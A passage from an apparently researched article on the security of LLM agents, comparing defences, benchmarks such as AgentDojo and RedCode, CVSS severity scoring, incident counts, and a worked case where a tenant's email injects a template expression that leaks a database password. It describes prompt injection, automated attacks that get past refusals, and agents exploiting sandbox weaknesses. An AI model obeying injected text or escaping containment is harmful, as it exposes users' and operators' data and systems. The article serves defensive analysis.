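Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, rate human approval as the most effective of six kinds of defence and the hardest to scale. They rate runtime controls, which include sandboxes and rules about tool calls, as strong containment with a high overhead. They base these ratings on their judgement of the literature, not on measurements. They also note that a rate limit can't prevent a single harmful action, and the mail agent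 needed only one to cause harm.

To limit excessive agency, OWASP advises developers to give an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and fewer permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. These limits help both agents and, unlike confirmation, don't depend on users understanding what they approve. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach one record and not the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry." Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with the emphasis, arguing that a restricted agent is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but an assistant that summarises mail seems unlikely to need a shell for such repairs.

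### Tests of agents that mostly run no code

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: banking, an office workspace, travel and Slack. The agent works on a user's task, and a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker task in version 1.2.1, 560 of them in the workspace setting. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal with the required arguments. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

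Defences often lower both numbers. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured GPT-4o's utility under attack at about 61% with no defence, 32% with a detector that looks for injected text and 70% when the harness repeated the user's request. These figures somewhat understate what the agents can do, because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the task needs. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the injection has replaced.

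*AutoDojo* (2026) tested a detector called PIGuard with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time even with no defence. PIGuard reduced this to zero, but attacks that adapted their wording to the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in banking. PIGuard also reduced utility when there was no attack, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

A smaller test in *CT0* (2026) shows that a guard doesn't have to have such large drawbacks. It used 32 tasks and two fixed attacks to test three guards: two modes of a security model, S1 and S2, and a fixed text pattern.

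| Guard | Successful attacks (of 64) | Tasks completed without attack (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 | 4 | 13 |
| S2 | 2 | 22 |

The text pattern blocked all 64 attacks, but with it in place the agent completed only 18 of 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 when unguarded. The difference between two and four successful attacks is too small to rank the guards on security, but the difference in completed tasks is more convincing.

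Attacks can also succeed more often when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. In the banking tasks, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the most to the agent and 13.9% when the user had specified the task fully. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default prompt, but often because it put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. To measure their own defence, the researchers then told the model that it had enough information to act. The hesitation they removed is a useful control for a company that wants to prevent bad transfers.

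### Tests of agents that run code

RedCode is the best-known benchmark for agents that run code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that RedCode has more than 4,000 test cases in Python and Bash (a common Unix shell), with results for 19 models. Agents were more likely to refuse risky operating-system actions than code with a subtle fault. According to *RedCodeAgent* (2025), the RedCode-Exec portion covers 27 risky scenarios in eight categories. That paper also adds an automated attacker that looks for ways around refusals, and reports that it often succeeded and was rarely refused across several coding agents.

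A newer test, *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026), takes most of its goals from RedCode and runs the agents in a Docker container. It scores an attack by its visible effects, such as tool calls, program output and changed files. This is stricter than checking whether the agent agreed to a request, though it can miss partial harm.

These tests mostly measure whether an agent will run something dangerous, and a sandbox is meant for the cases where it does. SandboxEscapeBench, also covered in the *Balkanization* review, comes closer to testing the sandbox itself by putting agents in containers with known kinds of weakness. Capable models found and exploited those weaknesses. Malicious code can also do nothing harmful until it is outside the sandbox, as did the version that got past Kan and colleagues' monitored sandbox.

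A good AgentDojo score is weak evidence that an agent can safely use a shell. AgentDojo treats each successful attack as one bad tool call, and two of 64 attacks succeeded with the S2 guard. If the tool can only send messages, the result is two bad messages, but if it is a shell, either call could run the attacker's program, and the benchmark doesn't measure what would contain it.

RedCode has the reverse gap, because an agent can refuse every dangerous command and still email a price list to a stranger. An email with an attachment doesn't look dangerous. A RedCode score also can't be read as a rate of unexpected code execution, because RedCode-Exec gives its risky instructions to the agent directly, as a user would. If the operator had agreed to run that user's commands in that place, the four-step procedure would call the result tool misuse.

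### How severity is scored

In their taxonomy, Hossain and colleagues rate the severity of code injection and sandbox escape as critical and that of tool manipulation as high, based on the worst cases in the literature. CVSS scores instead depend on how an attacker gets in and what is lost.

Version 3.1 rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) separately. Each counts as 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one, and together they give

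impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A).

If the harm stays within the vulnerable component's own area of control, the CVSS score is 6.42 × impact + E, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. E measures how easy the attack is. It is 3.89 for a low-complexity attack over a network that needs no privileges and no action by the user, and 1.83 for a low-complexity local attack that needs no privileges but needs the user to act. If the harm spreads to components under another authority, the scope has "changed", and CVSS uses a slightly different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08.

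EchoLeak is a data leak with two published severity scores. The GitHub Copilot settings flaw allows code execution and is scored 7.8. The table includes two hypothetical rows to show the effect of each choice separately.

| Case | Attack | C, I, A | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, US National Vulnerability Database | Network, no user action | high, none, none | Unchanged | 7.5 |
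| The same, with a small loss of integrity | Network, no user action | high, low, none | Unchanged | 8.2 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | Network, no user action | high, low, none | Changed | 9.3 |
| GitHub Copilot settings flaw | Local, user action | high, high, high | Unchanged | 7.8 |
| The same losses over a network | Network, no user action | high, high, high | Unchanged | 9.8 |

So Microsoft's score puts the leak well above the code execution, and the other database's score puts it slightly below. Most of the difference between the two EchoLeak scores comes from scope, which is a judgement about where one component ends and the next begins. (Version 4 drops the scope setting and rates losses in the vulnerable system and in other systems separately, which is one reason the two versions can disagree about the same flaw.)

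The label has some bearing on the score. A leak that affects only confidentiality can't score above 8.6 in CVSS 3.1, while running code often threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability. But a command that runs in an empty sandbox and affects none of the three would score 0. A company that sorts its queue by label, with code execution first, would deal with that command before EchoLeak.

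### How counts depend on the rule

The four versions of the bookkeeping assistant's incident show how much counts can depend on the counting rule. Classifying by type of tool gives three cases of tool misuse and one of unexpected code execution. The four-step procedure gives two of each. Giving each incident every label that fits produces four cases of tool misuse and two of code execution, or six labels for four incidents. Classifying by entry point gives four prompt injections.

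Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on agent security. They report that flaws in the "action layer" appear in 4.7% of the papers, code execution security accounts for 3.5%, and agents with tools account for 12%. The 4.7% and 3.5% figures come from different ways of sorting the papers, so the second can't be read as part of the first.

| Figure | Papers | What it counts |
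|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 4 | Papers on tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape, all together |
| 3.5% | 3 | Papers about agents that run code |
| 12% | 10 | Papers about agents with outside tools |

The 4.7% therefore can't be split into tool misuse and code execution. The four layers also overlap, since their counts add up to 119 for 85 papers. The review counts four papers in the action layer, but its taxonomy cites nine different works there. A third count, of how often each problem comes up, has 54 occurrences for tool manipulation and 13 for code injection. Hossain and colleagues warn that these are not numbers of papers.

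The review concludes that researchers neglect the action layer because prompt injection is easier to study. This is plausible, since testing a prompt injection requires only access to a model, while testing code injection requires a working agent. But the 4.7% is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the review lists AgentDojo under both prompt injection and tool manipulation, so some of the work on prompts is also work on tools.

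The incident corpus behind OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications is much larger. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that automatic classifiers sorted them. The corpus therefore mixes reported flaws with actual harm. It accounted for only a quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners accounted for the rest.

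Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. The counting rule could be another reason, since a classifier that sorts records by consequence would put many injections under another category, such as data leaks. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) notes that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list for agents.

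The list has no entry for tool misuse or unexpected code execution. Of the nearest entries, Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third and Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth. The list gives ranks rather than counts, the ranks depend mostly on a vote, and OWASP widened the output-handling entry in the same edition, so these changes don't show that misuse is growing while code execution declines.

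*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, accepts real breaches, published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations, and lets one entry have several OWASP labels. When it merges two reports of the same event, it keeps the labels from both and the higher severity, so well-publicised incidents tend to end up with more labels. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates actual harm from attacks that researchers showed to be possible, because "once mixed the counts mean nothing". That is right for anyone estimating how often agents do damage, but a bit too strong for someone who only wants to know which flaws exist.

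### A triage record

A property company's assistant answers tenants' emails with formal letters. Its write_letter tool pastes the model's text into a template and then renders the template, and its send_email tool sends the result to the tenant. One tenant asks about a broken boiler and tells the assistant to quote a certain line exactly in its reply. The line is a template expression, so the template engine evaluates it, and the tenant's letter contains the password to the company's database.

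| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Prompt injection in a tenant's email |
| Weakness | write_letter renders the model's text as part of the template; the process can read the database password |
| Path | Email, model, write_letter, template engine, send_email, tenant |
| Consequence | An outsider has the database password; whether anyone has used it is unknown |
| Primary label | Unexpected code execution |
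| Secondary label | Tool misuse (send_email delivered the letter) |

The four-step procedure determines the primary label, since the template engine ran the tenant's text without anyone having agreed to that. The secondary label covers any other category that describes a step on the path, and it should be left out of counts or counted separately.

A recipient list would not have helped, because the tenant was an approved recipient. The developer of write_letter should pass the model's text to a finished template as a value. Whoever runs the server should move the password somewhere that process cannot read it. Neither repair makes the leaked password safe again, so the company has to change it first.
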